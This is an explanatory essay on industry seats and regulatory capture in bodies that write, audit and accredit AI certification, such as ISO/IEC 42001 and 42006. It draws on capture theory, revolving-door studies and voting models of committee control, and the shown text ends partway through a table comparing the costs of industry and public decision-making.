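# Industry membership and regulatory capture in bodies that certify AI systems

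## What bodies certify AI systems, and what does it mean for industry to have seats on them?

Certification of artificial intelligence (AI) is a written declaration by an independent organisation that a company, or an AI product it sells, meets a published standard. Manufacturers, food producers and forestry firms have bought such certificates for decades, and the bodies that certify them have now extended their business to AI. Often the certificate is only a selling point, but sometimes the law requires an outside check. Under the European Union's AI Act, some high-risk systems must undergo third-party assessment before they can enter the market, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

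People from the companies being assessed often sit on the boards and committees of bodies that certify AI systems. They know the technology better than most outsiders do, but they also have a financial stake in the outcome. Each body decides, deliberately or by default, how many seats to give them.

### Four jobs

A standards body writes the requirements. An evaluator tests the product, or audits the company, against them. A certification body reviews the results and decides whether to issue a certificate, and an accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements, and accreditation as formal recognition that a certification body works to international standards. ISO writes standards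 but does not issue certificates, so it is incorrect for a company to call itself "certified by ISO".

One organisation can do several of the four jobs. Certification bodies usually employ their own auditors. BSI, the British Standards Institution, is the United Kingdom's national standards body and also sells certificates. Biometric Update reported that BSI added three AI services in October 2026: performance tests for applications built on language models, a review of how a developer manages the risks of a particular product, and a pilot assessment for high-risk biometric systems. Omkar Joshi, who runs BSI's AI business, said when introducing them that BSI had "led the way in the development of AI standards". An organisation in that position helps write the standards and earns fees from companies that want to show they meet them.

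### One certificate, start to finish

In January 2025 Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general AI models), announced that it held a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 (Anthropic, 2025). This is the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, published in 2023 by ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

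*IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), which is identical to the international text, sets out the duties. The company decides which of its activities the management system will cover, and its top management adopts an AI policy. Staff then assess the risks of the company's AI systems and the systems' possible consequences for individuals and societies. They choose controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk, compare them with a reference list in an annex, and write a "statement of applicability" that justifies each control they include or leave out. The company also sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. None of these duties sets a score that a model must reach or a danger that it must not pose.

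The ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, SC 42, writes the standards in this family. Its members are national standards bodies, and other international organisations take part in liaison (ISO, 2025, foreword). A developer therefore has no vote of its own, though its employees can serve in a national delegation.

The audit and the certificate came from Schellman Compliance, an American certification body. The general rules for certification audits are in ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard that covers management systems of any kind. India's accreditation body, NABCB, reproduces them clause by clause in a checklist for applicants, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). An initial audit has two stages. Auditors first read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready, then return to check whether it does what the documents describe. The people who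 ran the audit may not decide on the certificate, and neither group may handle an appeal. Auditors come back at least once each calendar year, and the certificate must be renewed in the third year. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024 and completed its first return audit a year later, reporting no findings.

The resulting certificate covers how a company manages AI, not the products it sells. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids the certified company to put the certification mark on a product or to imply that the certifier has approved one. Anthropic's certificate, for example, is not an assessment of its Claude models.

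The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American accreditor, accredits Schellman. Under ANAB's *Management Systems Accreditation Manual* (2021), assessors inspect a certifier's office and watch its auditors at work, both at least once a year. If a client refuses to let the assessors watch, the certifier must withdraw the client's certificate or remove ANAB's symbol from it. The client pays the certifier, and the certifier pays ANAB.

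ISO/IEC 42006 came out six months after Anthropic's announcement. ISO (2025) describes it as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. NABCB also reproduces its clauses, which deal largely with conflicts of interest and competence. A certifier may not advise an ISO/IEC 42001 client on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It may not run the client's internal audits under any name, or pass the certification audit to another firm. Auditors need at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection and at least one year of work related to AI systems. If a client declares source code or raw data too sensitive to show, the certifier must decide whether it can do an adequate audit without them. If it can't, the audit cannot go ahead until the client agrees to some form of access.

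*Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) recounts how Canada's accreditor accredited its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, MHM Advisory, against a draft of ISO/IEC 42006. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* page now lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the requirements for certifiers. The Canadian accreditor concluded from its trial run that ISO/IEC 42001, which is general by design, needs a companion scheme for higher-risk uses, with criteria that an auditor can test.

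Accreditation is voluntary, and ISO advises buyers that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. In Sartoretto's article, Jose Costa of MHM Advisory warned that without accreditation, nobody independent checks the certifier. Costa is right, though he has an interest in saying this because his firm sells accredited certification.

### Where the seats are

Four kinds of seat matter most. Members of a governing board approve the budget and hire the chief executive. Members of a technical committee write the requirements or apply them to cases. Members of a nominating committee propose who will sit on the board next. Whoever controls that committee can change the board's majority in a few years without winning a vote on policy. Members of an appeals panel hear complaints from those the body ruled against.

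The influence of a seat depends on what its holder can decide. Collin (2024), a director of the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), wrote in *Stakeholder Engagement at UKAS* that it has no shareholders but has 22 stakeholder members in four constituencies: customer representatives; government and regulators; business and industry; and professional, consumer and other organisations. These members vote at the annual general meeting, and in Collin's view the balance among them keeps any single interest from dominating. But if "customers" means UKAS's own customers, the laboratories and certifiers that pay it for accreditation, then two of the four constituencies are commercial. UKAS also has a Policy Advisory Council, whose members cannot outvote the board. According to UKAS's *Our governance*, the council advises the board, particularly on impartiality.

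ANAB's committee has more power. Its roughly 15 members take accreditation decisions and also act as ANAB's "interested parties" on impartiality, according to ANAB's *Management Systems Accreditation Committee* page. ANAB picks them for competence and for a balance of experience among industry, certification bodies, government, consumers and others. Under ANAB's 2021 manual, an appeal against an accreditation decision can consider only whether ANAB followed its procedures, so an appeal panel can't overturn a decision just because it was mistaken.

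Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, certifiers too must consult interested parties about threats to their impartiality, with no single interest predominating. The standard suggests a committee as one way to do this. The clause, as NABCB prints it, covers only consultation, and its examples of interested parties include the certifier's own staff and clients as well as regulators and consumer organisations.

### Who counts as industry

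Industry has at least four interests on an AI body, and they conflict.

Frontier developers are few and rich. They can send staff to every committee, and a costly requirement may suit them if it costs their smaller rivals relatively more. Smaller developers are hit hardest by the fixed cost of an audit and have the fewest people to spare for meetings. Firms that deploy AI built by others, such as banks and hospitals, want proof that what they buy works, and would rather the developer be held responsible for failures. But ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that provide it, so deployers can also be audited. Paid auditors and testers gain from every new requirement because it creates work they can sell, but they also lose clients who find them too strict, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

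Official schemes sort these groups differently. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC 42001 lists developers, deployers, testers and evaluators, and oversight professionals under "AI producers". IEC's stakeholder categories put testing, certification and accreditation bodies under "standards application", separate from "industry and commerce". ISO (2005) used six categories when organising the writing of its social responsibility standard: consumers, government, industry, labour, non-governmental organisations, and a remainder for "service, support, research and others". An auditor whose fees all come from AI developers would be a producer in the first scheme, outside industry in the second, and probably in the remainder in the third.

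An industry member is a board or committee member who works for, owns part of, or otherwise takes money from firms whose products the body judges. A public member, which some bodies call an "independent member", has no material business tie to those firms. The stakeholder mix is the share of seats or votes held by each group, such as industry, government, academia, consumers and workers.

Suppose a hypothetical board of 11 certifies AI models, and six votes make a majority. The first count of its industry members includes only people who work for an AI developer. The second uses the definition just given.

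| Who sits | Works for a developer | Industry member | Public member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three employees of frontier developers | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The head of a small AI company | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A partner in an audit firm with developers as clients | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A professor who consults for a developer for pay | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A retired executive who still owns a developer's shares | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A manager at a hospital group that buys AI tools | 0 | 0 | 0 |
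| A civil servant, a consumer advocate and a trade unionist | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 7 | 3 |

On the first count, industry holds four of the 11 seats, and the board can claim an outside majority. On the second, industry holds seven seats on the same board, enough to control every ordinary vote. The hospital manager fits neither category, because she takes no money from developers but her employer has contracts with them. If the body also judged the systems that hospitals run, she would become the eighth industry member.

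Actual membership lists can make it hard to tell how many seats industry holds. An undated and apparently older version of ANAB's *Management Systems Accreditation Committee* page names 15 people. Two work for BSI and Dekra, certification bodies of the kind the committee judges. Three come from Boeing, Gulfstream and Cargill, large companies of the sort that buy certificates. The chair and vice chair come from small firms whose line of business isn't listed. ANAB's own assessors hold two seats, universities two and an environmental law institute one. The list gives no employer for the remaining three people. Industry therefore has two, five or seven of the 15 seats, depending on who counts as industry, and could have as many as ten if the three people without a listed employer also belong to it. Who chairs a committee can also matter. ANAB's *Accreditation Committee for ISO/IEC 17065* page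 lists someone from PepsiCo as chair of its separate committee for that standard, which covers bodies that certify products.

### Capture, and three possible answers

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the body that oversees it away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. This can happen without bribery or rule-breaking, and theories of capture describe other routes to it besides holding a majority of seats.

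Having industry members does not by itself mean a body has been captured. An engineer from a frontier developer serves the public when she tells a committee that models can cheat on its proposed test, and perhaps no other member could have pointed this out. The same engineer may later argue for a threshold that her employer's current model passes, and the other members may not be able to tell the two kinds of advice apart.

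A body that writes AI safety standards, evaluates AI systems or licenses the evaluators can divide its seats in three ways. It can give industry a majority, so that the people who understand the systems and must follow the rules also make them, usually under the oversight of a government agency. It can give industry a minority, which keeps that knowledge within the body but leaves the deciding votes to others. Or it can give industry no seats and hear from companies only as witnesses. It would then have to find its expertise among people the companies do not pay, who may be scarce because developers employ so many of the specialists. The division of seats matters only to the extent that votes determine outcomes. If the developer also pays for the evaluation and controls access to the model, even a board with no industry members may have little left to decide.

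## How does an industry come to control the body that oversees it?

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries obtain regulation because it is profitable. He wrote that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. Most later work on capture starts from this argument. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers have come to identify the article with the idea.

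An industry can want four things from the state: cash, control over the entry of rivals, rules that hold back substitute products, and help in fixing prices. Stigler expected it to prefer control over entry to cash, because new firms soon arrive to share a subsidy. American quotas on imported oil, for example, cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have suited the industry equally well, but refiners preferred quotas because newcomers would have taken a share of the cash.

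Oil quotas cost Americans $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 each, and hardly anyone would study oil policy or change their vote over that amount. Elections are infrequent and each vote covers hundreds of issues, so a politician cannot win office on the support of people who oppose oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary shipyards. The oil companies had billions at stake and could repay a party with money, campaign workers and votes. Stigler also conjectured that a concentrated industry can put more resources into lobbying for a favourable law, because firms have less reason to leave the funding to others when there are few of them. Frontier AI developers are a concentrated industry. A lenient safety test could save each of them a great deal, while each member of the public bears only a small share of the added risk and cannot easily see it.

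Stigler's own evidence gives his thesis only limited support, because it shows that farmers and road conditions influenced regulation along with the railways. He studied the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were trying to hold off a new competitor. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across the states, limits were looser where railways mostly hauled freight over long distances, which trucks could not yet do well. They were also looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. These three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

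Stigler also examined when licensing laws were first passed for 11 occupations, expecting large and urban occupations to win protection early. Nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, and all nine were in the expected direction, but he conceded that the results were not robust. An essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, calls his general claim false but would accept it for "some important cases".

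### What strictness would a certifier choose?

Sam Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned Stigler's argument into a model and found that regulation gives producers less than a perfect cartel would. Peltzman's regulator wants political support, which it gets from consumers by keeping prices low and from producers by letting them earn profits. A price slightly below the one that maximizes profit would cost producers almost nothing and still please consumers, so the regulator chooses a lower price. But it doesn't side wholly with consumers either, unless the producers' support is worth nothing to it.

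The same reasoning applies to a certifier that chooses how strict to be. Let *s* be its strictness, π the industry's profit, and *M* the support that keeps the certifier going. A private body has no voters, so its support consists of things like clients' fees, government recognition and the trust of buyers. *M* rises with *s*, because the public values strict tests, and it rises with π, because companies reward a body that leaves them profitable. Profit falls as *s* rises. The certifier does best where

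∂M/∂s = −(∂M/∂π) × (dπ/ds)

Making tests slightly stricter wins the certifier some public support but also loses it some support because the added strictness lowers profit. If the gain in support is larger than the loss, the certifier benefits from tightening its tests. If the loss is larger, it benefits from loosening them.

As an invented example, let strictness *s* run from 0 to 10, and let public support be 10*s* − *s*²/2, which is highest at *s* = 10. Let industry profit be 100 − *s*², so that each further step in strictness reduces profit by more than the last. If each unit of profit brings the certifier *w* units of support, its total support is highest when 10 − *s* = 2*ws*, so it chooses a strictness of 10/(1 + 2*w*).

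| Support per unit of industry profit (*w*) | Strictness chosen | Industry profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 8 | 36 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 75 |
| 2 | 2 | 96 |

Capture is a matter of degree, because strictness falls smoothly as the industry's support counts for more. Seats on the board can raise *w*, but so can fees, information and job offers, so a board with no industry members could still choose a strictness of 5.

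Outsiders can rarely tell a demanding AI audit from an easy one. When they cannot, being stricter gains the certifier little public support, so even a small *w* will lower its standards.

Peltzman also concluded that a regulator spreads gains and losses between producers and consumers, so it protects producers more in a slump and consumers more in a boom. By analogy, a certifier might loosen its tests when AI revenues fall, even if its committee members stay the same. He further concluded that a regulator can gain by treating firms within an industry differently, so some producers may lose even when most win. A certifier could favor large developers at the expense of small ones, and calling that a victory for "industry" would be misleading.

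### How would anyone prove it?

If every overseer gives some weight to the industry, a loose rule does not by itself prove capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complained that scholars and commentators diagnose it far too readily. In their definition, the turn away from the public interest must be consistent or repeated, and it must happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself". To show it, an investigator needs three things:

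- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute
- a shift in policy away from that benchmark and towards what the industry wants
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would grow friendlier to the railways with age. Scholars quoted his letter for decades as evidence that the railways had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss treat it as a cautionary example, because it shows only what one interested observer predicted. According to Stigler, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted one new trunk airline since 1938. Carpenter and Moss think this case comes closest to meeting their test for capture, but even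 here they find the proof of industry action elusive.

The benchmark is likely to be the hardest part of proving capture in AI. Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked policy specialists what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals (*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, 2024). Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but the other goals ranged from community empowerment to legal certainty and innovation. A developer that argues for a lighter test can nearly always say it is defending one of these goals. The other two parts depend on records. An outsider who can compare successive drafts of a standard, and see who asked for each change, can at least look for a shift and its cause. If a body keeps its drafts and minutes private, capture may be impossible to prove even if it happened. Carpenter and Moss accept that their demand for proof of intent will miss some real cases.

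Carpenter and Moss separate weak from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the regulation or replaced it entirely. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common, and they object to treating every case of it as a reason to deregulate. A certifier with somewhat lenient AI tests may still catch careless companies. But if hospitals and banks drop their own checks because they trust its certificate, a lenient test could leave them worse off than no test.

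### Looser rules or higher walls

Stigler worried about industries that obtain too much regulation and use it against newcomers. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture, and contrast it with corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. They think most of the plausible recent cases are corrosive. One reason is that every firm in an industry can support lower costs, whereas an entry barrier helps some firms and hurts others. One form of corrosive capture is choosing a lenient overseer, as banks do when they adopt a legal form that puts them under the least rigorous regulator. An AI company that can choose among competing certifiers has a similar option.

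A frontier developer can benefit from a looser test, which saves money and lets it release models sooner, or from a costly one, which burdens smaller rivals more. It can even get some of both benefits. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to adopt what they already do. They would then face little new expense, while their competitors would have to catch up.

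Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak rules, or none, more than entry barriers. Only three discussed using regulation against competitors. One thought barriers were not yet a goal because AI developers had not found a way to make money, a reason that no longer holds. Another thought the idea made no sense because billion-dollar training runs already keep small firms out. That is true for the most capable models, but small firms can still build less capable ones, and they would have to pay for the same audits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also casts doubt on the idea that AI companies would seek entry barriers, because technology companies have seldom lobbied for them in recent decades. It adds that teachers, lawyers, doctors and media companies, whose work AI threatens, would have their own reasons to influence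 a regulator. People who want AI held back could therefore capture an AI oversight body.

### Influence without bribes

Carpenter and Moss's test does not depend on how the industry gets its way. The most common route is officials' dependence on the industry's knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that encourage capture: rapid innovation, a knowledge gap between firms and officials, and concentrated resources. AI meets all three. Officials who recognise how little they know ask the companies for advice, and the companies have a stake in the answer.

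Companies can exploit this dependence by supplying too little information or too much. Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, described the second tactic in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). American agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and the law gives commenters little reason to be brief. A company with a large staff can submit thousands of technical pages. Officials must spend their time answering them, and groups with fewer experts stop participating. A committee that writes AI tests is vulnerable to the same tactic if its public members attend in their spare time and its industry members attend as part of their jobs.

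A body's staff can also come to think like the industry. James Kwak (2014) called this cultural capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*. In ProMarket's account, Kwak argued that financial firms won over regulators before the 2008 crisis partly by persuading them that deregulation served the public. According to Kwak, regulators lean towards the views of people they see as members of their own group, people they regard as higher in status, and people they know socially. This can happen without a regulator noticing. Cultural capture is hard to prove because a change of opinion can have honest causes, and Carpenter and Moss count it as capture only if firms set out to produce it and it harmed the public.

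The prospect of a job in the industry may also affect how officials regulate it. They might go easy on the industry, or they might be tough to show future employers their skill. Research supports both accounts. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues studied 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, across 284 civil cases over misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the commission had on average been tougher. They recovered a larger share of investors' losses and were more likely to name the chief executive as a defendant. But the study found some signs of leniency among lawyers in the Washington office.

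In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. Other inventors cited these patents less often, which suggests that the patents were of lower quality.

The two results may be compatible. The SEC lawyers' future employers were law firms, which wanted people skilled at fighting cases, while the patent examiners were ruling on applications from firms that might hire them. An evaluator's staff are closer to the examiners, since their most likely next employers include the developers they test. But a tester who finds a serious flaw also demonstrates skill, so the patent result may not apply to AI evaluators.

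### The channels AI companies use

Wei and colleagues produced the first systematic account of these channels in American AI policy. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations. Four of the interviews were in Europe, and none were with people then employed by a company that builds general-purpose AI models. Each interviewee saw a table of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most at the time.

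| Channel | Interviews that named it as important (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Information overload | 1 |

Setting the agenda means deciding which problems and solutions other people discuss. Interviewees described companies that argued regulation would benefit China, or that published their own safety policies before any law was written so that legislators would start from them. Standards committees mostly discuss technical detail, and the former congressional staffer said companies like to fight over it because they hold the data and an outsider is bound to lose.

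Status mattered because some officials wanted to be close to famous chief executives, and because some companies claimed that only people who build AI are fit to judge its dangers. Nobody suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as Kwak argued they had with finance.

Some interviewees saw no major problem with the revolving door yet, while others expected one as soon as there were rules to enforce. Two independently raised the case of Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who joined the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company.

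Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, and none thought companies were then trying to do so through the structure of oversight bodies. Several did worry about private bodies, fearing that auditors might depend on the firms they audit or that industry might be over-represented on standards committees. One suspected companies of deliberately slowing such committees.

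These figures count interviews in which someone thought a channel important. They don't measure how much any channel changed policy. Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and the table they showed them may have prompted some answers. The interviews also predate most of the laws and bodies that now exist.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), extended the work with news reports instead of interviews. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 articles, 25 from their own collection and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. The most common were shaping public debate, for instance by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and breaking or stretching existing laws. They also found ten cases of the revolving door, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France.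 In four of the ten, officials still had a stake in a company while in public office.

Birhane and colleagues say that their study does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Two annotators read each of the 100 articles. They initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The choice of articles also mattered a great deal, with lobbying appearing in 40% of those from the researchers' own collection and 3% of those from Reuters. Their definition is also much wider than Carpenter and Moss's. A company that ignores copyright law breaks a rule, but that doesn't mean it has steered the body that enforces the rule. The study is useful for identifying tactics to watch for, but not for estimating how often they succeed.

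### Giving the public a seat

In *Tripartism* (1991), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that the trust that lets a regulator and a firm solve problems together also lets them make corrupt bargains. As a remedy, they proposed letting a public interest group see everything the regulator sees, join its negotiations with the firm, and take the firm to court under the same law. A company that wanted a quiet favour would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator, or hide the favour from the group. These powers go well beyond the consultation that ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires of certifiers.

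The weakness is that the company may win over the group too. The group's representative hears the same technical arguments month after month, may need money for the organisation, and may want a job in the industry one day. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer was to let other groups compete for the seat, so that a representative who grows too close to the company can lose it.

That defence needs challengers who do not depend on the industry, and in AI they may be hard to find. In ten of the 17 interviews in Wei and colleagues' study, interviewees named influence over academics as an important channel. Companies fund laboratories and professorships, and own the computing power needed for research on large models. One interviewee described asking a group of critics of corporate influence at an AI ethics conference how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and said that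 a large share had.

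## What difference does a majority of the seats make?

A majority makes the clearest difference when a board votes on a single question and any member can propose an answer. Suppose 11 members must decide how strict an AI test should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. The five industry members want 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. The six public members want 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9. If each member votes for whichever proposal is closer to their own number, the board will settle on 6, the middle member's number. Any stricter proposal would lose because six members want 6 or less, and any looser one would lose because six want 6 or more.

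Then the public member who wants 9 retires, and an industry member who wants 3 takes the seat. The middle number is now 4, so replacing one of the 11 members has made the test a third less strict. Giving a seventh seat to someone from industry who also wants 3 would not change the middle number.

Economists call this the median voter result. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, credit it to earlier work by Bowen and Black. On a closely split board, the deciding vote belongs to the majority member nearest the other side. With six public members, that is the most lenient public member, and with six industry members, it is the most cautious industry member. A company that can't win a sixth seat for industry can therefore still gain if a lenient person fills one of the public seats. If the most lenient public member had wanted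 4.5, the board would have chosen 4.5 from the start, and losing the public majority would have moved its choice by only half a point.

### Blocking votes and empty chairs

Some boards need more than a bare majority to act. If a 12-seat board needs eight votes, five industry members can block any proposal, because only seven votes remain. They can stop the board from adopting its first test, but if it already has a strict one, they need three votes from public members to loosen it. In AI, a high threshold probably helps industry more than the public, since a test written for last year's models can become less effective if the board doesn't update it.

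A balance rule that capped each interest at a third of the seats would limit industry to four of the 12, one fewer than it needs to block a decision. But if the rule treated developers and the auditors they pay as separate interests, each group could take four seats, and together they would have the eight votes needed to pass anything.

Absences can also reverse a majority. On a committee with 12 public and 10 industry members, three public absences leave industry ahead by 10 votes to nine. If every industry member attends and each public member independently misses one meeting in ten, industry will outnumber the public members at about 11% of meetings. If each public member misses one in five, the figure rises to about 44%. This difference in attendance is plausible because industry members can usually attend as part of their jobs. A quorum rule based only on total attendance would not help,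 because 19 of the 22 members would still be present. Requiring 12 votes, a majority of the full membership, would stop industry from passing anything by itself, but the nine public members present could not pass anything by themselves either.

### Who writes the proposals

Romer and Rosenthal pointed out that the median voter result depends on competition between proposals. They studied what happens when one party, such as a school superintendent, writes the proposal and voters can only accept it or let a fallback take effect. The median voter can't hold out for their ideal budget, because nobody will offer it, so they will accept anything at least as good as the fallback.

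Suppose that on the board of 11, which has six public members, an industry member who wants a strictness of 3 has the sole right to draft rules. If a draft fails, the existing rule stays. The middle member, who wants 6, will accept any draft at least as close to 6 as the existing rule.

| Strictness of the existing rule | Result if anyone can propose | Result if only the industry drafter can |
|---|---|---|
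| 0 (no test) | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 3 |

The drafter has the most power when the existing rule is far from what the middle member wants, in either direction. New AI bodies often start near the top row, where the public majority votes for a weak test because it is better than none. If the existing rule is 5, the drafter can't lower it and so proposes nothing.

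Romer and Rosenthal's version assumes that the official wants to spend as much as possible. It implies that voters can be better off if the official may levy some tax without their approval, because the official can then no longer threaten them with having no service at all. In Oregon at the time, school boards needed voters' approval only for spending above a legal base, which grew by 6% a year from a figure tied to the district's 1916 budget. The model implies that, among otherwise similar districts, those with lower bases should have had approved budgets at least as high as the others. For an AI body, the equivalent protection would be a reasonable government rule that takes effect if the committee fails to agree.

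A chair who controls the order of business can do more than a drafter with a single proposal. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals, choosing each after seeing the result of the last vote. One of its examples can have as few as three voters and has four policies, treated here as draft standards A to D, with D in force at the start. The chair, who does not vote, likes A best, then B, C and D.

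| Member | Favourite | Next | Next | Least liked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |

The chair holds three rounds of voting. She first proposes C against D, and members 2 and 3 prefer C. She then proposes B against C, and members 1 and 2 prefer B. Finally, she proposes A against B, and members 1 and 3 prefer A. The committee has adopted A, the chair's favourite, although all three members prefer D, the standard they started with.

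Members who see this coming can't easily stop it. If they reject C in the first round, the chair still has two rounds left, enough to get from D to B. If they accept C, they will end with A. Members 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so they vote for C even though they know it leads to A. Ali and colleagues proved that, given enough rounds, the agenda setter gets her favourite outcome as long as there is always some alternative that both she and a majority prefer to the current policy. In the standard model of voting on policy, this condition almost always holds once a decision has three or more dimensions. An AI standard easily has that many, such as which dangers to test for, where to set the thresholds, who runs the tests and what the company must publish. A chair can also make a vote more complicated by adding settled matters to it.

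Two features of the model limit how well it applies to real committees. Only the chair can make proposals, whereas members of most committees can at least ask for amendments. The model also requires a fixed last round. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work in which members can reopen a decision indefinitely and the agenda setter has much less power. A chair therefore gains from a deadline and has a reason to invent one.

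A strong chair is not necessarily bad. *Why a Group Needs a Leader* (Dessein, 2007) compares committees that decide by majority with committees whose leader decides after hearing everyone. In its model, letting the leader decide reduces the time members spend promoting their own proposals and often leads to better decisions. Giving the chair this power makes the choice of chair more important. A body with industry in half its seats and a public member as chair might be more independent than one with public members in half its seats and an industry chair.

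On company boards, too, the side with the most seats may not have control. Harris and Raviv (2005), in *A Theory of Board Control and Size*, noted that outside directors can control a board even when they are a minority, if they hold the key committees or if overruling them takes a supermajority. They also assumed that insiders had not captured the selection of directors. If insiders had captured it, Harris and Raviv would expect them to control the board, whether or not that was good for profits. By the same reasoning, industry would control an AI certification body if it had picked the public members who make up the majority.

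### When only industry knows the answer

So far we have assumed that every member knows how strict the test should be. Public members often don't, because developers hold most of the technical knowledge, so a public majority acting in good faith may choose badly. This is the strongest argument for industry control.

Economists have studied this problem with a simple model. In one version, the right strictness for a test lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only industry knows the right value, and it wants the test to be looser than that by an amount *b*. The harm to the public from a mistake is the square of the distance between the chosen strictness and the right one, so a test that is always off by 0.1 causes a harm of 0.01.

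If industry decides, it always chooses a strictness that is too low by *b*, for a loss of *b*². If the public decides with no information, its best choice is 0.5, which will sometimes be very wrong and gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

The public could also ask industry for advice and then decide for itself. Suppose the right strictness is 0.8 and *b* is 0.1, so industry prefers 0.7. If the public believed exact figures, industry would report 0.7. If the public learned to add 0.1, industry would subtract more, so the public can't rely on exact figures. Crawford and Sobel proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that an expert in this position will reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

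At *b* = 0.1 there are two ranges, 0 to 0.7 and 0.7 to 1. The public chooses 0.35 when it hears "low" and 0.85 when it hears "high". If the right strictness is exactly 0.7, industry wants 0.6, which is 0.25 from both choices, so it has no preference between the two messages. Below 0.7 it prefers to say "low" and above 0.7 "high", so it tells the truth in both cases. The ranges are unequal because industry wants looser tests. A company that asks for a strict test is speaking against its own interest, and the public learns more from that request than from a request for a loose test.

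The number of messages that industry can credibly send, *N*, is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. The average cost of public control with advice is then

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3

| Industry's bias (*b*) | Credible messages (*N*) | Cost if industry decides | Cost if the public decides with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.010 | 0.031 |
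| 0.20 | 2 | 0.040 | 0.061 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 0.123 | 0.083 |

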